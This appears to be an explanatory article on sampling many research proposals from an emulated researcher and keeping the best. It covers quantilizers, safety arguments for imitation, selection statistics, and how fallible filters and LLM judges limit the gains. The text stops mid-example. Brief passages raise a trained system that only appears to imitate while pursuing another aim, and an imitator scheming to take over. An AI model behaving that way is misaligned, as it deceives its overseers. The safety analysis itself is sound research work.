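# Drawing many samples from an emulated researcher and selecting the best idea

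## What does it mean to sample an emulated researcher and keep the best idea?

An emulated researcher is a model that produces what a particular researcher, or a researcher of a given kind, would produce in response to the same question. The usual candidates are language models, which can be trained on someone's writings or prompted with a description of the person to bring their output closer to what that person would write. The output varies from run to run, so an operator can ask the model the same question a thousand times and keep only the best research proposal. The hope is to get a researcher's rare good ideas without building a system that pursues goals of its own.

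Human researchers already work somewhat like this. Most scientists have many more ideas than they publish, and they drop most of them before telling anyone. Emulation allows many more attempts, and each has the same starting point because a model restarted from the same prompt carries nothing over from earlier runs. A person asked the same question a thousand times would get bored and remember their previous answers.

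### The procedure

Training adjusts a model until the probabilities it gives to possible continuations fit examples of what a researcher wrote when facing various problems. The resulting base distribution is the set of probabilities that the emulated researcher will produce each possible proposal before any selection. For example, when asked for the next experiment in some field, the model might suggest collecting more data 20% of the time, repeating a known result with a new method 10% of the time, and one of thousands of less common ideas the rest of the time. The emulation is calibrated if these frequencies match the researcher's own. If the researcher would suggest more data one time in five, a calibrated model does so in about 200 of 1,000 draws.

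A model trained only on a researcher's published papers learns the distribution of ideas that survived the researcher's own judgment, with most of the false starts missing. Notebooks, drafts and correspondence are closer to an unfiltered record of the researcher's ideas, but few researchers leave a complete set.

The operator next draws *n* proposals independently from the base distribution and passes them to a filter, which is anything outside the emulation that scores, accepts or rejects proposals. The filter might be a colleague or a second model that reads and grades the proposals, an experiment, or a proof checker (a program that verifies a mathematical proof line by line). A proposal's score is the number the filter assigns to it. Its true value is how good it really is, which people may not know for years.

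Finally, the operator keeps the proposal with the highest score. The whole procedure is called best-of-*n*. In symbols, the operator draws *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ from the base distribution *P* and keeps the *x*ᵢ with the largest score *S*(*x*ᵢ). The operator wants a proposal with a high true value *V*(*x*ᵢ) but selects using only *S*, so the procedure helps only to the extent that *S* and *V* agree. Some filters, such as proof checkers, return only a yes or a no. In that case the operator keeps every proposal that passes, which may be several or none.

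The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives an example using a model of human text. The prompt describes a good person who wants to accomplish some task and introduces that person's plan. A single sample gives a plan "no more powerful than a random good person" would produce. To get a better plan, the operator can either rewrite the prompt to describe an extremely capable person, which changes the base distribution, or keep the prompt, draw many plans and return the best one. The second method may produce what an able biologist would write "on their best day, having the best insight of their life". The post expresses only lukewarm support for this method, partly because each further bit of improvement requires steeply more samples, and the same computation may be better used to train a bigger model for longer.

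### The distribution and the single best guess

An alternative that takes less compute is to ask the model for the one proposal that the researcher would most probably make. Operators of language models often approximate this by having the model choose the most probable word at every step.

Always returning the most probable answer has the advantage of removing occasional mistakes. Suppose a researcher makes an algebra slip in one derivation out of ten, in a different place each time. Each particular slip is rare, so the most probable derivation is the correct one, and a model that always returns it will outperform the researcher. But an insight is also a departure from what the researcher usually writes, so this method removes insights too. Asking again doesn't help, because the most probable answer stays the same.

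An imitator can also surpass the people it imitates by learning something they don't know, which is easy to confuse with selection. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) gives the example of a model that learns to predict records of astronomical observations and picks up cycles no human had noticed. It also describes a person who answers every concrete question correctly but has a mistaken theory of why the answers are right. The person relies on that theory for abstract questions, such as where a quantity reaches its maximum, and gets them wrong, but a model trained on enough of the concrete answers could learn the true relationship. These gains come from what the model has learned and can appear in a single answer, whereas drawing many samples helps find good answers that a person gives only occasionally.

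Suppose, as a running example, that a researcher facing an open problem comes up with a proposal worth pursuing one time in 1,000, and that the other 999 proposals are dull, wrong or already done. The figure is only an illustration, and nobody has measured such a rate for a real scientist. Any particular page of text is extremely improbable word for word, so the probability of an idea is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways the researcher might have expressed it.

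At one proposal per working day, the researcher would need about four years to produce 1,000 proposals, of which one would be good on average. The most probable proposal is routine, so a model that always returns it will never produce the good one. A single random draw from a calibrated emulation has a 0.1% chance of being good. A pool of 1,000 draws contains one good proposal on average, and the operator can run the draws in parallel. Good proposals lie in the tail of the base distribution, its rare, extreme end, and best-of-*n* is a way to reach them without waiting four years.

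### Where the proposal comes from

Jessica Taylor laid the formal groundwork. In 2015 she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, and she was concerned about maximizers, which are systems that search the available actions for the one with the highest score. If the score leaves out something that people care about, a strong enough search will tend to find actions that exploit the omission. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work, gives the example of a system that is tasked with winning money on the stock market and does not consider whether it causes a crash.

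Taylor's remedy was the quantilizer, which ranks the options in a base distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. The base distribution could be human behaviour, with each action weighted by how likely a person is to perform it. MIRI described the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, potentially more useful than "a digitized human". Taylor also proved limits on the harm a quantilizer can do relative to its base distribution. The forum's index page on quantilization dates her first post there to 28 September 2015 and describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

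Best-of-*n* is similar to quantilization, because the best of ten draws usually lands in the top tenth of the distribution. Ryan Carey points out in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that a quantilizer purely imitates when *q* is 1 and approaches a maximizer as *q* shrinks towards zero. Likewise, best-of-*n* is pure imitation when *n* is 1 and moves closer to maximization as *n* increases.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, examined the imitating end of the scale in *Against mimicry*. His "copycat" is an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. He thought the idea more sensible than it looks and answered several easy objections to it. To make sense of a person being in the machine's situation, for instance, one can imagine the person operating the machine by remote control and have the model predict those commands. If the person is bad at the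 task, the model can imitate a person who has help from another AI system. Christiano ultimately rejected the copycat, however, because a machine that cannot match a person exactly may fail in ways the person would not.

Unlike either of them, John Wentworth was writing about research ideas in particular. In a post on the Alignment Forum (as johnswentworth), he considers simulating a group of alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what their makers intend, and having them solve that problem. He calls this easily the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas", for two reasons. First, the simulated researchers should do no worse than the real ones would have done, and might do better by working faster than real time. Second, imitation is simple to train for, and the resulting system is about as well aligned as the people it copies. The second reason depends on his stated assumption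 that training produces a system that really does imitate, rather than one with some other aim that happens to imitate during training.

His enthusiasm has limits. The ideal version, he writes, would run uploaded minds for a long time in a stable environment suited to research. People usually mean something much weaker, such as prompting a language model for a post he will write in 2050, which requires the model to extrapolate far beyond any text it has seen. He also argues that imitation allows only a limited amount of selection before it becomes dangerous. Even so, his advice to anyone facing a human-level language model next month, with no way to delay its release, is to ask it for future alignment research, starting with dates not far ahead and reading each output before requesting more.

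Best-of-*n* requires less extrapolation in one respect. Wentworth had decades of simulated work in mind, whereas a pool of proposals needs only an hour or so of a researcher's thinking, repeated many times. But the model must still produce something absent from its training data, because an idea worth having is one that nobody has written down yet.

### The appeal, and what it depends on

The safety argument for imitation is that the copycat, in Christiano's words, "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it will not scheme to take over the world unless its user would. He makes a related point in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, which describes a game where a person performs a task in a way that is easy to copy, a machine tries to copy it, and an evaluator tries to tell the two apart. Nothing in this game selects for consequences in the outside world, and only the human's decisions steer towards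 a result. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten extinction and concludes that all six are flawed.

These arguments concern imitation alone. Using a filter to keep the best of 1,000 samples adds a modest search for whatever the filter rewards, while a single draw involves no such search. The imitator still has no goal, but the imitator and filter together behave slightly as if they had one, and more so as *n* grows.

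The reason to accept that drawback is that imitation alone is limited. Carey observes that projects that imitate human reasoning can basically deliver only faster thinking, not better thinking. Selection is meant to improve quality somewhat too. The idea is that the distribution already includes the work a researcher does on good days, so we only need to find it. Whether this succeeds depends on three conditions, and the running example shows how each can fail.

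Sampling many proposals and keeping the best works only if the emulated researcher produces good ideas often enough. If one proposal in 1,000 is good, a pool of a few thousand will probably contain some. If only one in a million is good, the same pool will almost certainly contain none, and a pool large enough to contain one would take a lot of work to write and far more to judge. A faithful emulation won't produce an idea the researcher could never have had, however many times it is sampled.

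If a pool of 1,000 proposals contains one good one on average, the filter has to pick it out from about 999 bad ones. If the filter scores even one bad proposal above the good one, the operator ends up with a bad proposal even though the emulated researcher produced a good one.

The imitation also has to be accurate for the researcher's rare good ideas, where accuracy is hardest to check. A model could match the researcher perfectly on 999 ordinary proposals out of 1,000 but replace the one good proposal with something that only reads like an insight. If a colleague compared fifty real proposals with fifty imitated ones, the real set would contain no good proposal about 95% of the time. The colleague would then most likely see no difference, and the model would pass the test even though it couldn't produce the good ideas it was being sampled for.

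Evidence on all this is indirect, because nobody has yet run the procedure as described. Today's generators of research ideas are general-purpose language models prompted for ideas, not faithful emulations of individuals, and human reviewers or other models rank the results. Most of these generators have also been trained further to give answers people like, which moves their output away from the distribution of any human author. We can learn a fair amount from experiments with them about filters and about how varied a large pool of machine-written ideas is, but much less about whether a model that copied one particular scientist would have that scientist's best ideas as often as the scientist does.

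## How much better is the best of n ideas if the filter never errs?

A filter that never errs scores every proposal at its true value, so the operator always picks the best one in the pool. No real filter is this good, but the assumption gives an upper limit on what selection can achieve, which depends only on *n* and the base distribution.

### The chance of at least one good idea

Let *p* be the probability that a single draw is good. Then *n* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the pool contains at least one good idea with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

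In the running example *p* is 0.001, so a pool of 1,000 draws contains one good idea on average. Some pools contain two or three and more than a third contain none, so the chance of getting at least one is 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3/*p* draws, which is 3,000 here, and raising it to 99% takes about 4,600. A researcher who has good ideas half as often needs a pool twice as large for the same chance.

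In the formula, *p* must be the rate for the specific problem, because an average over many problems can mislead. Suppose 1% of the researcher's proposals are good on one open problem in ten, and none are good on the others. The average rate is still one in 1,000, but 1,000 draws on a single problem succeed only about 10% of the time, because extra samples do nothing where *p* is zero. If a good idea for any of ten such problems would do, the operator should make 100 draws on each, which raises the chance of at least one good idea to almost half.

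### When quality follows a bell curve

Ideas also differ in how good they are. Suppose their true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The best of *n* draws is below some level *z* only if all *n* draws are. The probability of this is Φ(*z*)ⁿ, where Φ(*z*) is the share of single draws below *z*. The expected maximum is the mean of the best draw's distribution.

The expected maximum has no exact formula for general *n*, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways of computing it. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 ln ln *n* + 0.942)⁴ for *n* up to 100 million. The table lists the expected maximum, in standard deviations above the researcher's average idea, next to a simpler formula.

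| Number of draws, *n* | Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) | √(2 ln *n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The first ten draws bring more improvement than the 990,000 draws that separate the last two rows. The best of *n* draws should lie near the level that only one draw in *n* exceeds. For a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding *z* falls roughly as e^(−*z*²/2). Setting that equal to 1/*n* gives *z* = √(2 ln *n*), which grows slowly with *n*. This approximation overstates the gain because the true tail is somewhat thinner, and the error shrinks slowly. *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables* reports a simulated value of about 3.63 at *n* = 4,096, compared with 4.08 from the approximation.

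Selection also makes the outcome more predictable. The best of 1,000 draws varies from pool to pool with a standard deviation of about 0.35, compared with 1 for a single draw, according to a second formula from Balakrishnan and colleagues.

### When a few ideas are worth far more than the rest

The gains differ considerably under a heavy-tailed distribution. The standard case is a power law, where the share of ideas with a value above *x* falls as *x*^(−*a*), and *a* is the tail exponent. As before, setting *x*^(−*a*) equal to 1/*n* gives *x* = *n*^(1/*a*), so the maximum grows as a power of *n*. Newman derives this growth rate in full in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*.

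With a tail exponent of 2, a hundredfold increase in *n* makes the best idea about ten times as valuable. If the power law holds over the whole range, then by Newman's formula the expected best of 100 draws is worth 8.9 times the average idea, rising to 89 times for 10,000 draws and 886 times for a million. In the normal case, going from 10,000 draws to a million adds one standard deviation.

The value of the best idea also varies widely between pools of the same size. For a tail exponent of 2, the variance is infinite. In half of all pools of 1,000 ideas, the best idea is worth between 13 and 29 times the average, but in one pool in twenty it is worth 70 times or more.

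The log-normal distribution, where the logarithm of value follows a bell curve, falls between these cases. The table's figures then apply to the logarithm, so each extra standard deviation multiplies the value by a fixed factor. The maximum grows faster than in the normal case but eventually more slowly than any power of *n*.

### Which shape does research quality have?

Nobody can measure the true value of ideas on a large scale, so the evidence comes mostly from citations, which are spread very unequally across papers. *How Popular is Your Paper?* examined 783,339 papers published in 1981 and their citations up to June 1997. Of these, 2,103 had more than 200 citations, 282 had more than 500, and 64 had more than 1,000. The most-cited paper had 8,907. A tail exponent of 2 fits these counts fairly well. It predicts that one in 25 of the papers with more than 200 citations would have more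 than 1,000, which is 84 papers, compared with the actual 64. Newman also finds an exponent of about 2 for papers with at least 100 citations, but he uses the same 1981 papers, so his result is not independent confirmation.

*Zipf's law and log-normal distributions in measures of scientific output across fields* (2010) reports tail exponents between 1.41 and 2.13 for 86,443 Slovenian publications, depending on the set of publications. A hundredfold larger pool would improve the best paper by a factor of 26 at the low end of that range and about 9 at the high end.

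The power law itself is disputed. Newman warns that it is only one of several curves that can fit very skewed data. The review *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that researchers have recently questioned how common power laws are, and it calls for better statistical tests.

These figures also pool the work of many scientists, whereas an operator sampling one emulated researcher draws from one person's distribution. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, by Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, is more relevant here. They reconstructed thousands of scientific careers, counted each paper's citations after ten years, and found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. This is roughly what we would expect if each paper were a fresh draw from a fixed distribution.

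Their model treats a paper's impact as a product, *Qp*. *Q* belongs to the scientist and stays constant over a career, while *p* is the potential of the project, which the scientist picks at random from a distribution that is the same for everyone. Both are log-normal. The variance of log *p* is 0.93 and that of log *Q* is 0.21, so most of the variation in impact is among papers by the same scientist, which is encouraging for repeated sampling. By these estimates, the best of 100 papers by one scientist typically has about 11 times the citations of that scientist's median paper, and the best of 1,000 would have about 23 times.

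The choice of researcher still matters. In this model, a scientist whose log *Q* is one standard deviation above average gets about 1.6 times the impact from every paper. An operator using an average scientist would need nearly six times as many draws to make up the difference at *n* = 1,000. Sinatra and colleagues conclude that higher productivity alone cannot substantially raise the chance of a very high-impact work.

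Whether this applies to ideas depends on what *p* measures. If *p* measures a project's potential, drawing more projects helps. But *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019), which applies the same model, describes *p* as representing outer factors, and luck in how others receive a paper doesn't help someone choose between proposals. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) cites studies of how misprints spread through reference lists, which suggest that authors copy about 80% of citations from other papers. If so, copying alone could make a few papers famous, and citations could have a heavy tail even if quality did not.

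A career also may not be a series of draws from one fixed distribution. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) argues that the *Q* model captures differences between people better than changes within one person's career. If researchers have hot streaks, it matters which years of a person's work the emulation imitates.

Citation counts therefore fit a skewed distribution better than a bell curve, and for individual scientists the best-supported shape is log-normal. The counts cover only published papers, and nobody has comparable data on the ideas researchers discarded.

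### What determines the best idea

The same statistics appear in research on brainstorming. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, point out that a company looking for a new product would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 100 merely good ones. They say the quality of the idea a group picks depends on four things: the average quality of its ideas, how many it has, how much their quality varies, and how well the group can tell which are best. A filter that never errs always picks the best idea, so only the first three affect the result.

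Their experiment compared two ways of organising a group. Forty-four students from a product design course worked in groups of four to invent either sports products or dormitory products for students. In the team condition, the four worked together for 30 minutes. In the hybrid condition, they spent 10 minutes alone and then 20 minutes together. Everyone took part in both conditions, and the groups produced 443 ideas. A separate panel of 41 business students rated the business value of each idea from 1 to 10, with at least 20 ratings per idea.

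| | Hybrid | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group in 30 minutes | 28.45 | 11.82 |
| Average business value of all ideas | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Average of the five best ideas generated | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Average of the five ideas the group chose | 4.63 | 4.77 |

The hybrid groups were ahead by 0.27 points on the average idea but by 0.85 points on their five best. The variance in quality did not differ clearly between the conditions, so most of the extra advantage probably came from having more ideas to choose from. Some of it may be luck, because the study used the same ratings to pick the five best ideas and to measure their quality, and a larger pool is more likely to contain ideas that were rated too high by chance.

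The last row shows the results without a perfect filter. Rank correlations between the groups' own rankings and the judges' ratings were below 0.2, and the hybrid groups' advantage in business value disappeared. Their chosen ideas still scored higher on how likely students said they were to buy the product, at 4.95 against 4.63.

The experiment cannot show whether the value of ideas has a heavy tail, because a scale that stops at 10 cannot record that an idea is worth 100 times the average.

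### Why a more variable researcher can be worth more

Variance is the easiest of the four determinants to overlook. In an earlier draft, Girotra and colleagues illustrate its effect with two pools of ideas that have the same average rating. Every idea in the first pool rates 5 out of 10. In the second pool, half the ideas rate 9 and half rate 1, so the best idea drawn from it will almost always be a 9.

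A researcher with a lower average can still produce the better best idea if their ideas vary more. If a researcher's ideas follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected best of *n* is *μ* plus *σ* times the figure in the first table. Suppose researcher A has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and researcher B has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A is the better choice for a single proposal. Their expected bests are equal at about 27 samples, and at 1,000 the expected best is 9.24 for A and 9.86 for B. If only ideas above 9 are worth pursuing, about one in 740 of A's proposals qualifies, compared with about one in 260 of B's.

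The operator should therefore not choose whom to emulate by average quality alone. It is unclear how often this matters in science. In the model of Sinatra and colleagues it never matters, because every scientist draws *p* from the same distribution, so a scientist with a higher average also has a higher expected best idea at every *n*.

### Measuring the amount of selection

The simplest measure of selection is the number of bits, log₂ *n*. Keeping the better of two proposals is 1 bit of selection, and keeping the best of 1,024 is 10 bits. If quality has a tail exponent of 2, every 2 additional bits double the value of the best idea. If quality follows a bell curve, each additional bit adds less than the one before.

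Language model researchers more often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection moves the output distribution from the base distribution. It is the average, over selected outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability after selection to its probability before. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The standard figure for best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) starts from the fact that selection multiplies the probability of each output by *n* *u*ⁿ⁻¹, where *u* is the share of base draws that score lower. This multiplier reaches its maximum, *n*, for an output at the very top. Its logarithm is ln *n* + (*n* − 1) ln *u*, and ln *u* averages −1/*n* among winning outputs, which gives the formula. For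 *n* = 1,000 the result is 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits, slightly less than the 10 bits from counting samples.

Gui and colleagues also show that the winner beats a fresh draw from the base distribution with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), and that no other way of reweighting the outputs with the same KL divergence improves on this win rate by as much as one percentage point. The gap is largest at *n* = 2.

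The formula is exact when outputs vary continuously and no two have the same score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general it is only an upper bound, though several earlier papers had treated it as an equality. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is nearly exact when *n*² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1.

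Whole pages of text easily meet that condition, but a filter that only accepts or rejects creates ties. In the running example, if the operator picks at random among the good proposals, or among all of them when none is good, the true divergence at *n* = 1,000 is 3.7 nats, compared with 5.9 from the formula. However large *n* gets, the true divergence can't exceed ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, because once the output is certain to be good, further sampling changes nothing.

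## How much of the gain survives a fallible filter?

Any filter that an operator can use makes mistakes. A filter that gives each proposal a graded score puts some of them in the wrong order, and one that only accepts or rejects proposals accepts some bad ones and rejects some good ones. Under simple assumptions, we can calculate how much these mistakes reduce the gain, and improving the filter often helps more than making the pool much larger.

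### Graded scores

Suppose that scores *S* and true values *V* are jointly normal across proposals, with correlation *r*, and that both are measured in standard deviations from their averages. Then *V* = *rS* + *e*, where the error *e* averages zero and is independent of the score. The proposal with the highest of *n* scores has an expected score equal to the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws. Its expected error is still zero, because the operator selects on *S* alone. Its expected true value is therefore *r* times that expected maximum.

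| Number of draws, *n* | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.59 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 3.08 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 | 2.43 | 3.89 | 4.86 |

A filter with an *r* of 0.3 gains 1.16 standard deviations by choosing from 10,000 proposals, while one with an *r* of 0.8 gains 1.23 by choosing from ten. The weaker filter would need about 28,000 proposals to match the stronger one. With *r* at 0.2, which is higher than the groups in the brainstorming experiment by Girotra and colleagues achieved, choosing from 1,000 proposals gains 0.65 standard deviations, less than a perfect filter gains from three.

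A fallible filter loses more in absolute terms when value is log-normally distributed. Sinatra and colleagues' estimates imply that a perfect filter choosing among 1,000 papers by one scientist would typically pick one with about 23 times the median citations. A filter whose score had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of citations would typically pick one with 12 times the median, and a correlation of 0.3 would reduce this to about 2.6 times.

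A fallible filter also picks a good proposal less often. To match the running example, we call a proposal good if its true value is in the top thousandth. A perfect filter picks a good proposal from 63% of pools of 1,000. This falls to about 22% when *r* is 0.8 and to about 1.4% when *r* is 0.3.

Drug companies face the same trade-off when they screen many molecules with cheap tests that only partly predict how a drug will work in patients. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, cite an estimate that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley modelled the test result and the clinical outcome as jointly normal and calculated how many of the accepted molecules would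 succeed. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation between test and outcome by 0.1 helped more than screening ten times as many molecules. When the correlation was very low, even screening several orders of magnitude more molecules made little difference.

The formula above gives similar results. Raising *r* from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the expected gain by 25% for any pool size, while going from 1,000 draws to 10,000 increases it by 19%. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the industry's tests have become less predictive over the decades, which would explain why costs rose despite better tools. Their model shows that a small decline could account for the rise, but not that the decline happened.

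The normal model implies that a larger pool always helps if *r* is positive, but with other kinds of error the selected idea can get worse as *n* grows.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Even if every score is unbiased, meaning that its random error averages zero, the winner's score will be too high on average, because a proposal is more likely to come top if its error is positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that people who choose by estimated value should expect to be disappointed.

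With three equally good options and normally distributed errors, the winner's score exceeds its true value on average by 0.85 standard deviations of the error, which is the expected maximum of three draws. With 1,000 equally good options, the excess would be 3.24. The excess shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the original article reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure for true values one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54 after a reader pointed out a fault in their simulation.

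If proposals' true values are normally distributed, a fraction *r*² of the winner's apparent lead over the average proposal is real, where *r* is the correlation between the filter's scores and the true values. When *r* is 0.3, the top-scoring of 10,000 proposals appears to lead by about 12.8 standard deviations of true value. Its real lead averages 1.16, so 91% of the apparent lead is error. When *r* is 0.8, the top-scoring of ten proposals appears to lead by 1.92 and really leads by 1.23.

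Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which here means multiplying each proposal's lead by *r*². If all the scores are equally noisy, the same proposal still wins, but the operator has a better idea of how much to expect from it. If some proposals are harder to judge than others, the adjustment can also change the winner, because it pulls noisier scores further towards the average.

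Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a statistical model of this kind on language models that rewrote their own instructions. The language model wrote four new versions at a time, and the procedure kept the one that scored best on a small selection set of questions if it beat the current version. A separate set of 600 questions gave a good estimate of each version's real improvement. With 16 questions in the selection set, the first kept rewrites appeared to improve accuracy by 9.1 percentage points more than they really did, and the statistical model predicted 9.0. With 64 questions the excess was 3.2 points against a prediction of 3.8, and with 256 it was 0.1 against 1.3. For individual tasks, the predictions could be off by several points.

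The same bias affects comparisons between pools of different sizes. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), two systems with identical true performance each searched a set of candidates and reported the best score. The inflation grew from 1.5 percentage points with 3 candidates to 4.0 with 50, and the system with more candidates reported the higher score in 71–88% of comparisons. An operator who compared two emulated researchers by their top scores would likewise tend to favour the one that had produced more proposals.

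Rescoring the winner with evidence not used to choose it removes the bias on average, but the new score is still noisy. When Hu and Tang measured an improvement with 64 fresh questions, single estimates were typically off by about 6 points.

### Filters that accept or reject

A yes-or-no filter can be described by its sensitivity *t*, the share of good proposals it accepts, and its false positive rate *f*, the share of bad proposals it accepts. If a share *p* of all proposals is good, a randomly drawn proposal has probability *pt* of being good and accepted, and probability (1 − *p*)*f* of being bad and accepted. The filter's precision, the share of accepted proposals that are good, is therefore *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

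Suppose the filter accepts 90% of good proposals and 1% of bad ones, and apply it to 10,000 proposals from the running example. About 10 are good, and the filter accepts 9 of them. It also accepts about 100 of the 9,990 bad ones. Only 9 of the 109 accepted proposals are good, a precision of about 8%. Precision is this low, even though the filter rejects 99% of bad proposals, because only about 1 in 1,000 proposals is good.

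A second filter can greatly increase precision. The ratio of good to bad proposals starts at 1 to 999, and the first filter multiplies it by *t*/*f*, which is 90. A second filter with the same rates, and with errors independent of the first filter's, multiplies it by 90 again. That leaves about 8.1 good proposals for every bad one, a precision of 89%, but only 81% of good proposals pass both filters.

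The benefit is much smaller when the two filters make the same mistakes. If the filters' errors are independent, the second filter rejects 99% of the bad proposals that passed the first. If it rejects only 90%, precision is 45%, and if it rejects half, precision is 14%. If it always agrees with the first, precision stays at 8%.

Scannell and Bosley give an example with graded tests, each passing the top 10% of candidates. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 to the true outcome gave higher precision than two successive tests with correlations of 0.7 or three with correlations of 0.6, where the successive tests were correlated with one another. Finding one good candidate required screening 14 candidates with the single test, 33 with two tests and 70 with three.

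Language models used as judges share many errors. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) tested eight judges on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of them. Adding judges can even lower precision if the operator follows the majority vote.

Suppose that a fifth of wrong answers are convincing enough for any given judge to accept them 80% of the time, and that no judge ever accepts the rest. A single judge then accepts 16% of wrong answers. A majority of many judges accepts all the convincing ones, which is 20% of wrong answers, or 1.25 times as many. If a single judge accepts each right answer 90% of the time, the majority accepts nearly all of them, or about 1.11 times as many. Precision falls because false acceptances grow by the larger factor. Iyengar proves that, when the number of samples is large,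 whether precision rises or falls depends on which of these two factors is larger, and finds that real judges lose precision in this way on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

Requiring every judge to agree would instead raise precision, because two judges in the example would both accept 81% of right answers but only 12.8% of wrong ones. For research proposals, a second filter probably helps most when it works differently from the first. A quick experiment, for instance, is unlikely to share the errors of a reviewer who judges proposals by how plausible they sound.

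### Missed ideas and false positives

Drawing more samples can make up for good ideas that the filter rejects, but it doesn't reduce the share of accepted proposals that are bad. Suppose the operator picks at random among the accepted proposals and counts the attempt as a failure if there are none. Let *a* = *pt* be the chance that a draw is both good and accepted, and let *s* be the chance that it is accepted, good or not. Iyengar derives the probability that the operator picks a good proposal after *n* draws as (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ). The first factor is the filter's precision, which doesn't depend on *n*. The second is the chance that the filter accepts at least one proposal, which approaches 1 as *n* grows.

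The table applies this formula to the running example. The last column adds a strict filter that rejects 90% of good proposals but never accepts a bad one.

| Draws, *n* | Perfect filter | One filter (accepts 90% of good, 1% of bad) | Two such filters with independent errors | Strict filter (accepts 10% of good, no bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 5.5% | 7.7% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.3% | 53% | 9.5% |
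| 10,000 | >99.9% | 8.3% | 89% | 63% |
| 100,000 | >99.9% | 8.3% | 89% | >99.9% |

With the single filter, nearly all the benefit comes from the first few hundred draws, but the result is still a large improvement on the 0.1% chance of a single unfiltered draw. The strict filter starts out much worse and needs ten times as many draws as a perfect filter, but with enough draws its chance of success can approach 100%.

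*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) proves the same asymmetry: false positives impose a ceiling on best-of-*n*, while false negatives alone only slow the approach to 100%. When a filter makes both kinds of error, false negatives also lower the ceiling somewhat, because precision depends on the ratio *t*/*f*.

Their measurements suggest that some widely used filters have the more harmful fault. A process reward model grades each step of a solution separately. One such model, Qwen-PRM-7B, accepted 95% of correct steps on the benchmark PRMBench, but also 69% of incorrect ones. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this leniency partly to training data in which most steps are correct, even in solutions that go wrong later. Their own training method lowered the false positive rate to 47%. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, accepted 83% of correct steps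 and 42% of incorrect ones. A filter with GPT-4o's rates would roughly double the ratio of good to bad proposals in the running example, from 1:999 to about 1:500.

The reassuring result about false negatives assumes that every kind of good idea has some chance of passing the filter. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) note that a filter could in principle reject every correct solution, though they are unsure whether this happens in practice. This risk seems more serious for research ideas than for code. If a reviewer rejects anything unfamiliar, drawing more samples will not get an unfamiliar idea accepted.

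### An experiment with programs

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling directly for computer programs. They used HumanEval and MBPP, which are collections of small programming tasks with a few tests per task, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. They filtered programs with the original tests and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the extended ones. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

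In one task, a model had to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Its function also rounded decimals down to whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones.

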